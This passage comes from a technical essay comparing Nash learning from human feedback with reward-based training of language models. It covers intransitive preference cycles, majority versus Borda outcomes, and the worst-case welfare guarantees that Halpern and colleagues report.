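Maximizing the average score and maximizing the win rate are also different goals, even when Bradley–Terry scores fit perfectly. Munos and colleagues describe three responses with scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and policies that must give the first response twice as often as the second. Among these policies, the one with the highest average score never gives the third response. Yet a policy that always gives the third response beats it in 50.5% of comparisons. Occasional excellent responses can give a policy a high average score even if it loses most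 comparisons. Any limit on the policy, including a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, can make the policy with the highest average score differ from the one with the highest win rate.

In the summarisation experiment, the judge's win rates contain cycles among the trained policies, but the experiment doesn't measure cycles among responses. In one cycle, a policy made by averaging the parameters of successive versions from a training run beat RLHF 51.0% of the time, RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, and self-play beat the averaged policy 51.2% of the time. All three leads are within sampling error.

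Zhou and colleagues report non-transitive behaviour in their preference model because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference policy. This result violates strong stochastic transitivity by about one percentage point, but it isn't a cycle, since MPO and Nash-MD both beat the reference.

Cycles clearly matter in some simulated control tasks, because researchers built them into the preferences. In one task from Colaço Carr and colleagues, one behaviour of a walking robot is preferred to another if it does better on two of three features, and the best policy spends equal time on each feature. No scalar reward expresses that preference. But their algorithm also generally learned more efficiently than SPO on 11 tasks with ordinary scalar rewards, so its advantage doesn't depend on cycles. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human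 Feedback* also reports faster learning than reward-based methods on control tasks, and robustness to intransitive preferences.

Researchers could isolate the effect of cycles in language models by running the same self-play algorithm with two preference models, only one of which can represent cycles. Huang and colleagues' self-play experiment, described earlier, came close to this test. Neither the GPM nor the hybrid had a clear lead over Bradley–Terry at both model sizes. If representing cycles helped much, we would expect a more consistent advantage.

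### What a random draw means for users

The equilibrium's guarantee applies before the policy picks a response. A user receives one response, and in a cycle most raters prefer some other response to it. In the example, 70% of raters prefer C when the policy gives A, 80% prefer A when it gives B, and 60% prefer B when it gives C. Averaged over the equilibrium's choices, 68% of raters prefer another response to the one the policy gives. This share would fall to 60% if the policy always gave C.

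So the equilibrium is worse than a fixed choice by this measure, although its worst-case result against a rival is better. In the preference game, the rival must choose without seeing which response the policy picked, while a dissatisfied user sees the actual response and compares it with a better alternative. Users of an assistant are closer to the second case, and nobody is choosing a rival response to defeat the policy.

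The case for randomising is stronger when a cycle comes from pooling people with different tastes, because randomising keeps any one group from always getting its last choice. In the earlier Condorcet cycle, three equal groups judge by accuracy, completeness and concision respectively. If the assistant always gives A, the first group always gets its favourite and the second always gets its last choice. At the equilibrium, the assistant gives each response one third of the time, so over many prompts every group gets its first, second and third choices equally often, though the average user is no better off.

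Even then, a random draw is a poor substitute for finding out what a user wants. If users could ask for a short or a thorough answer, everyone could have their first choice. Halpern and colleagues describe other options, including showing several responses at once, training separate reward models for different groups, and adapting the assistant to each user. They also note that sampling from a mixture of policies can help in creative work, where variety is useful in itself.

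If each rater's own preferences are cyclic, there are no groups to treat fairly. If all raters used the majority-of-attributes rule in the side-effects example, the equilibrium would give each response one third of the time. One user in three would receive C, the short list with several mistakes about a medicine. A developer who cares about accuracy should change the labelling instructions instead of randomising among the responses.

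### Majority winners and compromises

NLHF without a penalty always returns the Condorcet winner when there is one, which Liu and colleagues count as an advantage over reward training. In their example, two of five labelers rank three responses 1, 2, 3, and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 is the Condorcet winner, with 60% of the vote against each of the others, but reward training favours response 1 because it has the highest Borda count.

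Response 3 may not be the better choice, since two of the five labelers rank it last and nobody ranks response 1 last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities. Critics have traditionally complained that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. The better rule depends on whether the assistant should satisfy a majority or avoid responses that many people dislike.

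The same point limits the claim that NLHF preserves minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative and 49% prefer another, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives the majority's choice. It gives some probability to responses that minorities prefer only when no response can win a majority against all the others.

A more general argument for NLHF concerns how much people value the responses. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem for annotators who each value every response between 0 and 1 and choose according to a Bradley–Terry model. A parameter η, unrelated to the step size above, describes how sharply their choices reflect differences in value. We can judge a method by the ratio of the best possible policy's average value to that of the policy the method finds. When η is large, the worst-case ratio for the equilibrium is about η/2. For ordinary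 reward training without a penalty, it is at least about η. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee a better ratio than the equilibrium.

This result doesn't require cycles, and it still holds with a penalty if the comparison is with policies that stay equally close to the reference. But it concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that NLHF gives more value in a typical case. A ratio of η/2 also allows large losses when η is large. The losses come from the data as well as the method, because one comparison per annotator isn't enough to distinguish a population with no preference from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of people in the population. Developers could then choose openly between maximising average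 value and protecting the people who would be worst off.
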